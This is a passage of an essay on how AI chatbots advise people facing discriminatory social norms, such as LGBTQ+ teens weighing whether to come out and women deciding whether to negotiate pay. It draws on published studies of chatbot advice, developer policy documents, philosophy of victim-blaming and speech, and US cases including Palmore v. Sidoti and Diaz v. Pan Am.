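In July 2023, Lissak and colleagues collected several such answers from ChatGPT, including its first answer to the 16-year-old who wanted to come out to her brother. A 15-year-old boy who said he was from Afghanistan asked whether to tell his school friends about his sexual orientation. ChatGPT suggested that he might start with a close friend and didn't mention that gay people in Afghanistan can face the death penalty. It advised an ultra-Orthodox Jewish girl to consider talking to a trusted rabbi with experience of such questions, which in her community could lead to conversion therapy.

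Lissak and colleagues had three queer evaluators rate answers to 80 posts from an online forum for LGBT teenagers. On a scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT scored 0.86 for safety, compared with 0.55 for the most popular human comments. But ChatGPT scored only 0.31 for taking the writer's family, culture and religion into account. A prompt of a few lines that told it, among other things, to ask about these raised that score to 0.40 and the safety score to 0.91. Part of the problem, then, was that the chatbot had not asked.

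Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ users and 13 others for *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*. One lesbian user had rehearsed coming out to her brother by having a chatbot play him. The real conversation went just as the rehearsal had, but she called the method risky and said "I was lucky", because her brother wasn't homophobic. A chatbot given no information about a brother will probably play an agreeable one. Another user told a chatbot that colleagues picked on him for being gay and had stopped inviting him to lunch. It told him to quit his job. This advice took the sanction into account but ignored what he would lose by quitting.

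*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a chatbot may now assume too much about a user's troubles. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.3 50 real questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups, each in three versions: the original, one with a statement that the writer was straight, and one with a statement that the writer was, for example, gay or transgender. They ran every version three times, for a total of 450 answers.

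The practical guidance was broadly the same in all three versions, and the chatbot never refused to answer. But it mentioned the writer's identity in response to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and only 2 of the straight ones. In 9 cases, the coders judged that it had dwelt on a queer identity that was irrelevant to the question. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, it told him that many gay men carry "subtle social pressure" and use humour as a shield. When a lesbian asked how to help her severely depressed daughter, it sympathised with the mother and offered to give practical advice if she wanted it.

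These counts may be somewhat high, because Callihoo and colleagues recorded a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three runs. A person who begins a question with "I am a lesbian" may also have a reason for saying so, and it is reasonable to wonder whether other people's hostility is part of the trouble. The chatbot was wrong to assume that hostility when it could have asked. Models made a similar mistake in the salary advice, where they assumed a woman's priorities from her name.

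The study did not focus on whether disclosure was safe, so it doesn't show whether the older error persists. Researchers could test this by repeating the girl's first question, in which she doesn't mention her brother's views, and counting how often a current model asks how he might react, or whether she depends on him for a home, before it suggests what to say.

The people who most need to be asked that question may have nobody else to ask them. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026. Averaged over 15 situations involving health or relationships, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to have consulted a chatbot. Many preferred friends and family. Those who did use chatbots often said they had no such support or were not yet out. One lesbian in a rural, religious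 area said she would rather ask an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than the people around her.

The girl can't easily check a chatbot's forecast of her neighbours' reactions, because asking them would give her away. Telling the chatbot may also be risky. A transgender man in the survey avoided discussing his gender with chatbots because he feared leaving a record that the government could use. An adviser that asks about danger should therefore ask only for what it needs to know. Asking the girl "Could he hurt you or get you thrown out?" would be enough, and she would not have to name him or say where she lives.

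### Advice that is too hesitant or too sure

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) suggests that some models describe harmful behaviour in relationships accurately but tend not to tell people to act on it. The study compared advice from four inexpensive models with the most popular human comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum.

The comparison used word lists to score how strongly each answer favoured leaving the relationship. Human comments averaged 0.58, while the models averaged between 0.20 and 0.40. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as people did. In one post, a woman said her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling, said she didn't need his permission to live her life, and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano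 called her feelings understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

Uncertainty about the facts doesn't seem to explain the models' caution. On the 891 posts where all four models had separately classified the problem as some kind of harm, the human comments scored 0.64 and the models scored only 0.39. The models scored 0.28 on posts where none of them had identified harm, so identifying harm made them only a little more likely to recommend leaving.

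van Nuenen also examined 153 posts on which at least 70% of the human comments favoured leaving. There the top comments scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. This result is less persuasive, because choosing posts on which people favoured leaving was bound to produce a high human score. The posts that the models themselves had classified as harmful are a fairer test.

Van Nuenen stresses that the forum isn't a reliable guide to what someone should do. Its voting system rewards blunt verdicts, and its users tend to assume that a person who leaves has money and somewhere to go. In some families, a wife who leaves faces poverty, violence or the loss of her relatives, and the strangers who tell her to go won't bear those consequences. But talking openly with a controlling husband can be dangerous too. An adviser could tell her plainly that she is entitled to leave and help her plan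 when and how to do it safely.

The models' restraint seems to be partly a default style. When van Nuenen asked them to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in recommending an exit shrank by 38%. Further training on human preferences may encourage this restraint, but van Nuenen couldn't separate its effect from those of the training text or the models' design.

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 descriptions of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had been cold in two meetings for no stated reason. They judged that 63 of the 72 answers, including all 18 about the workplace, recommended a course of action that assumed one reading of the situation. The other 9 left the ambiguity open.

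The study is small, and its answers date from March 2025. One researcher coded them with no second coder to check, and the instructions told the models to help someone interpret the situation, which invites an interpretation. The two findings are still compatible. When a question about friendship involved an unpaid debt, Gemini advised "a direct, but gentle, conversation". Yuan and colleagues consider this too definite because nobody knew whether the friend had forgotten the money or was avoiding the subject. In van Nuenen's study, the same kind of suggestion is judged too weak when the other person is plainly controlling. In both studies, models recommended talking things over largely regardless of how strong the evidence was.

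That habit is a particular problem where a norm restricts what people may say. Talking to her brother is the dangerous act for the girl, and asking her manager how he feels about women who negotiate may be enough to mark the woman at the firm as one. Better advice would depend on something she can find out more safely, which is what happened to other women there who negotiated. If one of them kept her standing, she can probably negotiate too. If the last one lost her projects, she might get an outside offer first, though that could also provoke hostility.

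### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution says Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. It also says Claude should avoid needless caveats and unsolicited moralising, volunteer information that a user would want, and be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

By that standard, Claude should tell the woman about a likely penalty even if she asks only for a number, and then let her choose. If it lowers the number because it expects a penalty, it should say so. But the largest salary gap in Born and colleagues' audit came from a Claude model, so the document is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than of Claude's behavior.

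OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls for consistent treatment of people in similar situations but allows a model to consider relevant context, such as culture and local law. A documented risk of backlash could count as relevant context, but a woman's first name alone could hardly justify a lower salary target. The document also says the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". A model that follows this should not encourage a teenager to come out merely because she sounds eager to.

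In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. Under these, the model should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals and encourage support from trusted people offline. For the girl, this favours asking about her brother before helping her plan what to say to him. The model should also be careful about whom it recommends, since the adults a teenager would usually turn to may be the people she has to fear if her family is hostile.

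## Whether advising someone to comply expresses approval

Suppose a chatbot correctly predicts the penalty and advises the woman at the firm not to ask for more money. She may take this to mean that asking would be wrong. Police forces have for years faced a similar complaint about their advice to women on avoiding attacks.

According to BroadAgenda's *The dilemma of rape avoidance advice* (2019), the SlutWalk protest movement began after a Canadian police officer said that "women should avoid dressing like sluts in order not to be victimized". After Eurydice Dixon was murdered in Melbourne in 2018, Australian police told people to "stay safe". Critics on social media replied that this shifted the blame for men's violence onto women, according to an article in The Conversation.

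The critics objected that the police seemed to approve of rules for women about what to wear, how much to drink and where to walk, not that they approved of rape. The advice at the firm is even closer to the norm itself. The managers enforce a rule that women should not ask for money, so an adviser who says "don't ask" repeats that rule, whereas an attacker in a park need not be enforcing any rule that women should stay out of it.

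### The victim-blaming argument

Holmen (2024), in *Situational Crime Prevention, Advice Giving, and Victim-Blaming*, reconstructs the critics' case as a short argument:

1. Promoting victim-blaming is morally wrong.
2. Giving potential victims advice on how to prevent crime promotes victim-blaming.
3. Therefore, it is morally wrong to give such advice.

Holmen defines blaming a victim as declaring that the victim is at least partly morally responsible for the harm. The argument is valid, but its second premise could mean that people who give the advice are blaming victims (direct blame), that the advice makes others more likely to blame victims (indirect blame), or that it makes victims more likely to blame themselves (self-blame).

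Holmen rejects the argument from direct blame. Blaming people involves claiming that they did something wrong, and someone who merely says which behaviour raises the risk of crime doesn't claim that. Blame is also about what a person has done, whereas advice is about what to do next. If the police imply that a woman who ignores their advice will have only herself to blame, Holmen would call that a warning or a threat of blame.

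Holmen concedes that the line depends partly on the audience, since people may hear official information as an instruction. He is also persuaded by the feminist argument that some campaigns and safety apps imply that a woman who ignores them is inviting assault. West Yorkshire Police, for example, warned young people against free drinks with a slogan that ended "The price you pay could be rape". At the firm, someone who says "if you ask now, you may lose the promotion" blames nobody, but someone who says "if you ask now, don't come crying to me" threatens to blame the person who asks.

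Holmen thinks that even if advice could blame people in advance, this would sometimes be acceptable. He imagines a town where shopkeepers keep displaying their most expensive goods within easy reach of shoplifters. The authorities tell them to move the goods to avoid wasting police time, and add that the community will blame them if they don't. This seems fair, because moving the goods takes them little effort. Holmen thinks such blame is justified only if it is reasonable to demand the precaution, and that it isn't reasonable to demand that women stay out of public places or dress in a certain way. It also seems unreasonable to demand that a woman accept less pay than a man because her managers resent her asking for more.

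Holmen rejects the argument that blaming a victim is always wrong because it takes responsibility away from the offender. In Holmen's view, responsibility is not a fixed quantity for people to divide among themselves. Suppose three people each stab a man once, and he dies only because there were three wounds. Holmen thinks all three can be fully responsible for his death. A killer who acts alone also depends on circumstances he doesn't control, such as a sharp knife and an unarmed victim, yet we hold him fully responsible. Holmen sees no reason to treat dependence on other people differently. So an adviser could tell the woman afterwards that she had timed her request badly without excusing the managers who punished her. That criticism wouldn't imply approval of their rule either, since it can be imprudent to break a bad rule.

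Holmen takes indirect blame more seriously. If a national campaign tells everyone that a lock prevents bicycle theft, people may have less sympathy for someone whose unlocked bicycle is stolen. Holmen knows of no data on this effect for most kinds of advice. But in societies where many people already dismiss or disbelieve women who report sexual violence, those people may take advice to women about such violence as support for blaming victims. Holmen concludes that there is always a strong moral reason against giving this advice, though the harm it prevents can sometimes outweigh that reason.

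A private chat carries less of this risk than a poster campaign, because the woman's colleagues don't see it. The risk would return if it became common knowledge that chatbots tell women not to ask, because managers could then say that a woman who asked should have known better.

Holmen knows of no study showing that crime-prevention advice increases self-blame. Psychologists distinguish victims who blame their behaviour ("I walked home alone") from those who blame their character ("I'm too trusting"). Blaming one's character is more strongly linked to poor mental health and to becoming a victim again. Blaming one's behaviour often seems to do less harm and may even help people cope, perhaps because they can believe they will avoid the harm next time. Since the advice mostly concerns behaviour that people can change, Holmen speculates that any self-blame it caused would be the less harmful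 kind.

That defence would not cover the word "pushy". "Ask after the promotion round" is about something the woman can change, whereas "You'll seem pushy" encourages her to blame her character if things go badly.

### Attackers and floods

Minehan (2024), in *Stay away from the Park*, defends police who give women unsolicited safety advice, provided the advice is proportionate, easy to follow, based on evidence and likely to reduce harm. Minehan argues that such advice is like a warning about a flood or other natural danger in the relevant respects, so if the police may give one, they may also give the other. Minehan thinks this would hold even if sexism were widespread among police officers, and that sound advice can help women overcome their fear of crime and pursue their own goals.

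The comparison is a good defence of giving a warning at all. Nobody thinks an official who tells people to leave a flood plain approves of flooding, and an adviser who knew about the firm's managers and said nothing would be letting the woman down. But managers differ from rivers in ways that affect what the adviser should say.

Unlike a river that drowns someone, managers are responsible for whom they promote, and they can be persuaded to change their minds. BroadAgenda uses air pollution as a comparison instead. People may have good reasons to stay in a polluted city, and staying is one cause of their illness, but the polluters are to blame. An environmental agency that put all its resources into blaming residents for not moving away would be neglecting the polluters.

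A chatbot talking to one woman can't deal with her managers, but it can help her keep a record of what they say or find out whether the law protects her. Chatbots also talk to managers, and if one asks how to handle a "pushy" employee, the chatbot could ask whether he would mind the same request from a man. This might not always work. Holmen cites studies in which teaching men how to avoid committing sexual assault seemed to provoke victim-blaming attitudes in some of them.

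Managers can also hear what advisers say, and if they learn that everyone advises women not to ask, they may feel that their rule is normal.

Everyone who lives by the river has to take the same precautions after a flood warning, whereas the firm's rule costs only women money. Advice to keep quiet would fail Minehan's requirement of proportionality, because on the figures used earlier, a woman who keeps quiet gives up an expected 3,000 dollars to avoid an expected penalty of 2,400. The burden also lasts longer, since she can stay out of a flooded park for a week but might have to avoid the subject of pay for as long as she works at the firm.

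The difference most relevant to approval is that a river has no opinions, so a forecaster can't agree with it. Plenty of people think that women shouldn't press for money, so a woman who is told "don't ask" can reasonably wonder whether her adviser thinks so too. Minehan concludes that the police are justified in giving their advice, but women might still hear approval in it.

BroadAgenda tests an adviser's motives by looking at how the adviser judges women who ignore the advice. Researchers could try this on a chatbot by adding a later message in which the woman says she asked anyway and lost the promotion. The chatbot should treat the loss as something the managers did to her if it had only predicted the penalty, but might tell her she had been too demanding if it had absorbed their rule. The researchers would need to check what any criticism was about, because people also blame drivers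 who ignore flood warnings, if only for endangering their rescuers.

### Whether a remark can change what is permitted

Speakers with authority can change norms by speaking. A college president bans smoking by announcing a ban, and a boss ends an employee's right to stay in the building by saying "you're fired". Both have the power to change what others may do, they intend to do so, and their listeners recognise that intention. McGowan (2022) argues in *Beyond Speech Acts* that ordinary remarks also change norms, even without these conditions.

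Conversations have general norms, for example that people should say things that are relevant and that others can understand. What counts as relevant depends on what people have said so far. Philosophers describe this with the idea of a conversational *score*, which covers everything that affects how the conversation may properly continue. Every contribution changes the score, and so changes what is appropriate to say next. In McGowan's example, she tells a neighbour that her dog Braun is afraid to be left alone in the house. For the moment, "the dog" means Braun, and using the phrase for the neighbour's dog would be inappropriate. She has created a small norm for that one conversation, almost without noticing.

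McGowan thinks the same happens throughout social life. At a school reunion, Xian has good reason to resent her old friend Rory, but tells the rest of their old group that she can't wait to hug Rory. This makes it less acceptable for the others to be petty about Rory. Remarks can also create harmful norms this way when they draw on harmful norms in the surrounding culture. McGowan's main example is a man who angrily tells an Asian woman in the street that he lost his job because of "your virus".

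Suppose a colleague tells the woman at the firm over lunch, "Don't ask for too much, you'll seem pushy." "Too much" presupposes that there is a proper amount for her to ask for. "Pushy" makes her manner the topic, so asking why the managers mind would seem like changing the subject. The remark may also make it more acceptable for others at the table to comment on her ambition. On McGowan's account, none of these effects depends on the colleague's rank or intentions.

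A chatbot's remark could steer a conversation in the same way, but nobody else would be present, and any norm it created would apply only within that chat. The firm's norm depends on its employees' expectations, which one private remark can affect only through what the woman does or says afterwards.

In *Sometimes, It Is Just Words* (2021), Lengbeyer objects that people don't have to go along with a remark even within a conversation. They can dismiss, overrule or ignore it, so whether it changes a norm depends on how they respond (*uptake*). The woman could tell her colleague that she doesn't mind seeming pushy and would like to know what the men earn. This should be easier with a chatbot, since she doesn't have to worry about offending it or facing it again tomorrow. *Really Just Words* (2022) makes the harsher criticism that McGowan has merely redefined terms such as "norm enactment".

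Wodak (2024), in *Regulating speech*, agrees that ordinary speakers often change what is permitted but doubts that this explains the harm in sexist remarks. In one example from McGowan's book *Just Words*, a man boasts crudely to a male colleague about sleeping with a woman. McGowan claims the boast makes it permissible, there and then, to degrade women. Wodak thinks it spreads a false moral view instead. He relies on Bicchieri's point that people's commitment to a social norm depends on what others do and expect. Sexists often keep their views even when they know they are in the minority, so their commitment doesn't depend on others in that way.

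Wodak compares a talk he heard as a new international student with the philosopher Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation*. The book changed readers' beliefs about whether eating animals is morally permissible. The students learned from the talk that they should shake hands when they greet people, which is a belief about what is socially permissible. Wodak argues that sexist remarks are like the book.

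The lunchtime remark is more like the talk. The colleague tells the woman what people at the firm expect, and she would have no reason to heed the remark if they stopped expecting it. Wodak's objection is therefore weaker against advice than against boasting. But the talk passed on the existing custom of shaking hands to newcomers, who then presumably followed it. The colleague likewise passes on the firm's norm by giving the woman a normative expectation that she may not have had before.

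Caponetto and Cepollaro, in *‘Discrimination Preferred’*, take a position between McGowan and her critics. They discuss a white woman who abuses a black family in a restaurant. If bystanders let it pass, they argue, her outburst makes such abuse permissible there and even preferred, but not compulsory, so a white customer who then leaves the family alone hasn't broken any rule. They compare this to a job advertisement that accepts papers in any area of philosophy but adds "ethics preferred". They also point out that permitting an act implies that others ought not to penalise it. On this view, nobody at the lunch has to call the woman pushy, but it has become easier to do so and more awkward to object.

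### Warnings and threats

The philosopher Amanda McMullen argues that certain remarks about women who break sexist norms are conditional threats to other women in the audience (summarised in Popa-Wyatt 2024, *Harmful Speech and Contestation*). Suppose a manager says in a meeting that an absent colleague was "so pushy" about her raise. The women in the room learn that if they act as she did, they will get the same treatment. According to McMullen, such a remark is a threat when people conventionally associate it with the violation of a sexist norm, it derogates the woman it is about, and the derogation serves as a penalty.

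Warnings and threats can use the same words, but someone making a threat controls the penalty and says that he will impose it. Hart's gunman threatens his victim, while a bystander who whispers "he'll shoot you if you don't pay" is giving a warning. "You'll seem pushy" could be either, because the speaker doesn't specify who will think so. If a woman hears it from a friend in another department, it is probably a warning, but it is closer to a threat from her own manager, since he is one of the people who will judge her.

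A chatbot can't pass a woman over for promotion or leave her out of lunch for asking for more pay, so it can only warn her about those penalties. But on McMullen's account, derogation can itself be a penalty, and a chatbot can derogate her. If it tells her that asking for so much would be greedy, it has already imposed a little of the penalty she feared. If the chatbot belongs to her employer, she also can't easily tell whether it is warning her about the managers or speaking for them, and she may not know who will read the conversation.

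Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, raises the more basic question of whether chatbots really speak. Statements, promises and orders create commitments to other people. If a friend gives the woman a baseless warning, she can hold the friend to account. Löhr argues that we can't fill the responsibility gap chatbots leave by treating them as proxies for someone else, so either they don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. If chatbots don't speak, they could neither threaten nor warn in the full sense. Their output could still affect the woman much as a warning would, because she only has to believe the forecast to keep quiet.

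Whether she believes it depends on how much authority she grants the chatbot. It can't end her employment, as her boss can, but it may have the kind of authority a doctor has over patients who trust his advice, even if he is incompetent. If she regards chatbots as unbiased, as one respondent to the survey by Hobbs and colleagues did, she might take "you'll seem pushy" as a fact about herself, whereas she would suspect a colleague who said it of having a motive.

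### Three versions of one piece of advice

Suppose the chance of a penalty at the firm is 0.45, so that on the earlier figures asking now is worth −600 dollars. A good adviser would recommend against asking now. A chatbot could do so in at least three ways:

1. "Don't ask for too much right now. You'll seem pushy."
2. "I'd wait. From what you've told me, some of your managers hold it against women who ask about pay. My guess is that there's a bit less than an even chance they'd penalise you for it."
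3. "I'd wait. From what you've told me, some of your managers hold it against women who ask about pay. My guess is that there's a bit less than an even chance they'd penalise you for it. That would be unfair, since they don't mind when men ask. You could ask after the promotion round, get an outside offer first, or ask now anyway if the raise is worth the risk to you."

The "pushy" version doesn't mention the managers, so the penalty looks like a result of the woman's personality. This may matter because, as Pickard (2021) argues in *Responsibility and Explanations of Rape*, people tend to pick out as the cause of an event whatever seems abnormal against the norms they take for granted. After an arson attack, they mention the arsonist and not the oxygen. After a shooting in America, a supporter of gun rights will point to the shooter, while a supporter of gun reform may point just as much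 to the availability of guns. At the firm, someone who takes it for granted that women don't ask for money will explain a lost promotion by the woman's request, while someone who takes equal treatment for granted will explain it by the managers' reaction.

Pickard cites experiments in which Laura Niemi and Liane Young shifted blame by moving the focus of a story from the perpetrator to the victim, without changing the facts. Critics of *Megan's Story*, an Australian video about the risks of sexting, similarly objected that it concentrated on what happened to Megan and blamed her, according to *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*. The participants in the experiments were judging other people, so the effect on a woman reading advice about herself could differ. Still, naming the managers takes an adviser only a few words.

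"You'll seem pushy" also presents the reaction as certain. With the versions that give a chance, the woman can weigh the risk against what the raise is worth to her. She also learns from them that the estimate is based on what she has told the chatbot, so if she remembers that a colleague asked last year and got promoted anyway, she can say so and get a new estimate.

The version with a likelihood but no options leaves open whether the penalty would be fair. A woman who already thinks it unfair will probably assume that the chatbot agrees, while one who has heard all her life that asking is vulgar may assume that the chatbot thinks it fair. The chatbot can settle this in one sentence that includes a reason she can check. If she hasn't said how the managers treat men, it should make the judgment conditional: "If they don't mind when men ask, that's unfair."

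The options she is given affect what she is likely to say next. She will probably ask how to seem less pushy after the "pushy" version, and which option suits her best after the longest one. Asking now is on the list, so if she does it and it turns out badly, she won't have gone against the advice. Some safety advice also gives women more options. BroadAgenda reports that teaching women to resist sexual assault verbally and physically was effective in randomised trials, and this doesn't require them to stay at home.

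Researchers could test whether readers notice these differences. They could show each woman one version, chosen at random, and ask whether the adviser thinks women ought not to ask for money, who would be at fault for a lost promotion, and what she herself would do. They should also include a version with the options but without the sentence about fairness. If women gave the same answers to it as to the longest version, that sentence would be unnecessary.

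### When disapproval is unwelcome

Still, one argument for leaving the sentence out is that the woman asked about her salary, not for an opinion of her managers. Anthropic's constitution warns Claude against unsolicited moralising, and a chatbot that commented on the injustice of every workplace would be tiresome. It could also be wrong, because it has heard only one side.

These are good reasons to be brief, and to say nothing if she has already called the rule unfair. But the sentence is useful when the chatbot recommends complying, because she might then think it agrees with the managers. If it recommends asking, she can already tell that it doesn't think asking would be wrong.

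A user who accepts the norm has a stronger complaint about being lectured on it. An Orthodox Jew who asks what Jewish law requires would be right to resent a lecture on whether the law is fair. He needs only a detached answer. A woman who thinks it vulgar for anyone to press for money doesn't need to hear that her reticence is a product of sexism.

An adviser can usually respect such views by judging the penalty without judging the norm. Saying "They shouldn't hold it against you" criticises the managers without telling the woman that she ought to want more money. This matters even more for the 16-year-old whose brother has talked of killing lesbians. She might share her family's beliefs and think her own feelings wrong. If a chatbot attacked those beliefs, she might stop listening when she most needed help. The chatbot could still say that nobody has the right to hurt her, whatever her family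 believes.

That statement rightly takes a side against her brother. Milder penalties are harder to judge. If a woman's friends would avoid her for leaving their church, some people would call that cruel, and others would say that people may choose their friends. A developer that settled such questions for millions of users would have great influence over what people regard as fair. The chatbot could instead say who might avoid her and how likely that is, then ask what she thinks of it and give its own opinion only if she asks.

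## Deciding for someone on the basis of other people's prejudice

An adviser that has told the woman at the firm what to expect can leave the choice to her. Judges, managers and parents often use the same kind of forecast to decide something for another person, who has to live with the result. The argument from prediction doesn't apply to these decisions, because it concerns only making the forecast.

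### *Palmore v. Sidoti*

Linda and Anthony Sidoti, a white couple, divorced in Florida in May 1980, and Linda got custody of their three-year-old daughter, Melanie. In September 1981 Anthony asked a Florida court to transfer custody to him because Linda was living with a Black man, whom she married two months later. He also claimed that she had sometimes not cared for Melanie properly. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the Florida court made no findings about that claim. It found nothing wrong with either parent's devotion or housing, or with the respectability of their new spouses.

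A court counsellor recommended the transfer because the mother had chosen a way of life "unacceptable to the father and to society". The trial court held that the father's resentment was not enough reason to take the child from her. It criticised her for having lived with the man before marrying him, but it gave custody to the father mainly because it thought that, despite progress in race relations, Melanie would inevitably "suffer from the social stigmatization that is sure to come" once she reached school age. A Florida appeal court affirmed the decision without giving reasons.

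The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the custody ruling. The justices agreed that the child's welfare was the controlling factor. They also accepted much of the lower court's forecast, since it would "ignore reality" to suggest that racial prejudice did not exist, and a child with a stepparent of another race might face pressures that other children didn't. But they had "little difficulty" concluding that such prejudice was not a permissible reason for taking a child from her mother. Private biases may be beyond the law's reach, they wrote, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

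The trial court had called the stigma inevitable, while the justices spoke only of a risk. But even proof that most of Melanie's future classmates would taunt her would not have changed the result, because the justices held that the effects of racial prejudice, "however real", could not justify transferring custody.

The justices cited older cases in which officials had used predicted hostility as an excuse. Kentucky had argued that a law against Black people buying homes in white neighbourhoods would prevent racial conflict, and the Court struck the law down in 1917. In 1963 Memphis wanted to desegregate its parks slowly to avoid riots. In that case the Court did dispute the forecast, calling it "personal speculations or vague disquietudes", but it also held that officials may not deny people their rights because others are hostile to them.

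Melanie, not the justices, would have to put up with the taunts, which is one objection to the ruling. But the transfer also harmed her, and that harm was more certain than teasing that might begin years later. A rule that allowed such transfers would also let hostile neighbours determine which marriages make a mother lose custody of her child.

A more damaging criticism is that the ruling didn't help the mother much. McClain (2021), in a chapter also called *Palmore v. Sidoti*, recounts that she never regained custody. The justices did not act on her requests to have Melanie back while the case was pending, and state judges later helped her former husband keep the child. Her new marriage was troubled and short. Prejudice therefore had its effect even though the highest court had ruled that it was not a permissible ground. Anyone making such a decision should check the grounds beforehand,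 because an appeal may come too late to repair the damage.

The ruling also has a narrow legal reach. It applies the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the state, including its judges, but not a grandmother or a private club. It concerns race, and American courts examine racial classifications more strictly than those based on sex. The trial court had also found that the mother was a fit parent. Employment law governs whether a private firm may give way to its customers' prejudice against women.

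### Customers who prefer one sex

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes an exception, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Bona Fide Occupational Qualification Defense*, where religion, sex or national origin is a genuine qualification reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The exception doesn't cover race, so an employer cannot use it to defend hiring only white staff.

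In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan American Airlines, which rejected him because it hired only women for the job. Pan Am argued that its passengers preferred women, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted this as fact in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1970). In a survey commissioned by the airlines' trade association, 79% of passengers preferred a stewardess, 18% had no preference and 3% preferred a steward. A psychiatrist testified that women were better at calming anxious passengers in an airliner's sealed cabin. The court ruled for Pan Am.

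In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1971), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision without denying that passengers had this preference. The judges read "necessary" to mean a business necessity, not a business convenience. An airline's main function is to carry people safely, and nobody had suggested that male stewards would interfere with that. Pan Am still employed 283 of them on some foreign flights. The judges wrote that it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' prejudices decide whether discrimination was valid, when those were largely the prejudices the Act was meant to overcome.

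As in *Palmore*, the court accepted the forecast but rejected its use. Unlike the Court in *Palmore*, however, the Fifth Circuit allowed an exception: a company may take customers' preferences into account if they are based on its inability to perform its primary function. The size of the effect can therefore matter in employment law, in principle, although a drop in sales or passengers' comfort is not enough.

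The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act, takes much the same position. Its guideline *Sex as a bona fide occupational qualification*, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of the preferences of "coworkers, the employer, clients or customers", except where a job needs a man or a woman for authenticity, as with an actor or actress. Some employers appeal to customers' privacy instead. When the EEOC was asked about a rule barring men from changing babies' nappies, it replied that it knew of no court decision accepting sex as a qualification in those circumstances.

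People can also misjudge how prejudiced others are. Managers who are sure that foreigners won't deal with women, for example, may be relying on a stereotype of foreigners. In *Fernandez v. Wynn Oil Co.* (1981), an oil company argued that only a man could direct its international operations because South American clients would refuse to deal with a woman. The trial court agreed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the trial court was wrong about both the facts and the law, but Delia Fernandez still lost because the appeal judges accepted that she was not qualified for the job.

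### Cohen's kidnapper

None of these courts was dealing with the prejudiced people themselves. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), the political philosopher G.A. Cohen asked what happens when the people whose behaviour makes a forecast true use that forecast as an argument. His starting example is a kidnapping:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return this child unless her parents pay him.
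3. Therefore, the parents should pay him.

Paying might encourage more kidnappings, but with so much at stake the parents often have good reason to pay, and a friend could use this argument to urge them to. Now suppose the kidnapper presents the argument himself: "Children should be with their parents. I won't return your child unless you pay me. So you should pay me." The premises are still true and the conclusion still follows. But the kidnapper makes the second premise true by refusing to return the child, so the parents can ask him to justify his refusal, and he can't. Cohen grants that the kidnapper may even help the parents by telling them how to get their child back, but that doesn't justify his demand.

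Cohen builds a test on this. A policy has a *comprehensive justification* only if the behaviour it takes for granted is itself justified. We check this by imagining any member of society presenting the argument for the policy to any other member, and asking whether the speaker could answer the questions that arise. Cohen used the test against the British tax cut of 1988, which lowered the top rate from 60% to 40%. Its defenders said that talented people would work harder and that the poor would benefit. Cohen thinks a talented rich person could not make this argument to a poor person, who would ask him why he would work less at the old rate.

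The woman at the firm can ask her manager the same kind of question. A friend may tell her, "Women who press for money here get passed over, so I wouldn't." If her manager says it, and he is the one who passes them over, she can ask him why. If he answers "Because they're pushy," he is only repeating the rule. He might instead answer that he has argued for these women and that the rest of the promotion committee outvotes him. Then he isn't making the premise true, and his position is closer to the friend's. Most enforcers are somewhere in between, since each of them contributes a little to the penalty and can blame the others.

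Likewise, parents of the children around Melanie who would tell them to avoid her could not decently argue that she should live with her father because other children will avoid her.

Cohen's critics reply that people may be entitled to the choices he wants them to justify. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, discusses Cohen's example of Sarah, who would most like to be a doctor on £50,000 but would rather garden than practise medicine if both paid £20,000. Cohen says she could freely choose medicine at the lower salary because she thinks it right. Lang objects that this assumes what is in dispute. The value of choosing one's own occupation may be a reason to doubt that morality demands so much of her.

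Lang is defending people's freedom to choose their work, but some who enforce norms could also appeal to their own freedom. A colleague who stops inviting the woman to lunch can say that he may eat with whomever he likes. That is a valid defense, even if it doesn't make him kind. The kidnapper can't use it, and it hardly helps a manager deciding on promotions, because the firm has asked him to judge people's work.

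### Paying with someone else's money

Cohen's argument counts against the kidnapper, not the parents who give in. It therefore can't by itself explain what was wrong in Florida, where the trial court neither taunted Melanie nor threatened to. The explanation has to do with who bears the burden of giving in.

Suppose the parents can't raise the ransom, so the mayor takes the money from a neighbour's bank account. The mayor's reason is as good as theirs, and he is no more responsible for the kidnapping than they are, but the neighbour can still complain that nobody asked him. He would have less to complain about if the mayor had spread the cost over all the taxpayers, and more if the mayor had picked him because the kidnapper disliked people of his religion. The trial court did something like the last of these when it accommodated other people's prejudice at the expense of a mother whose marriage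 was the target of it.

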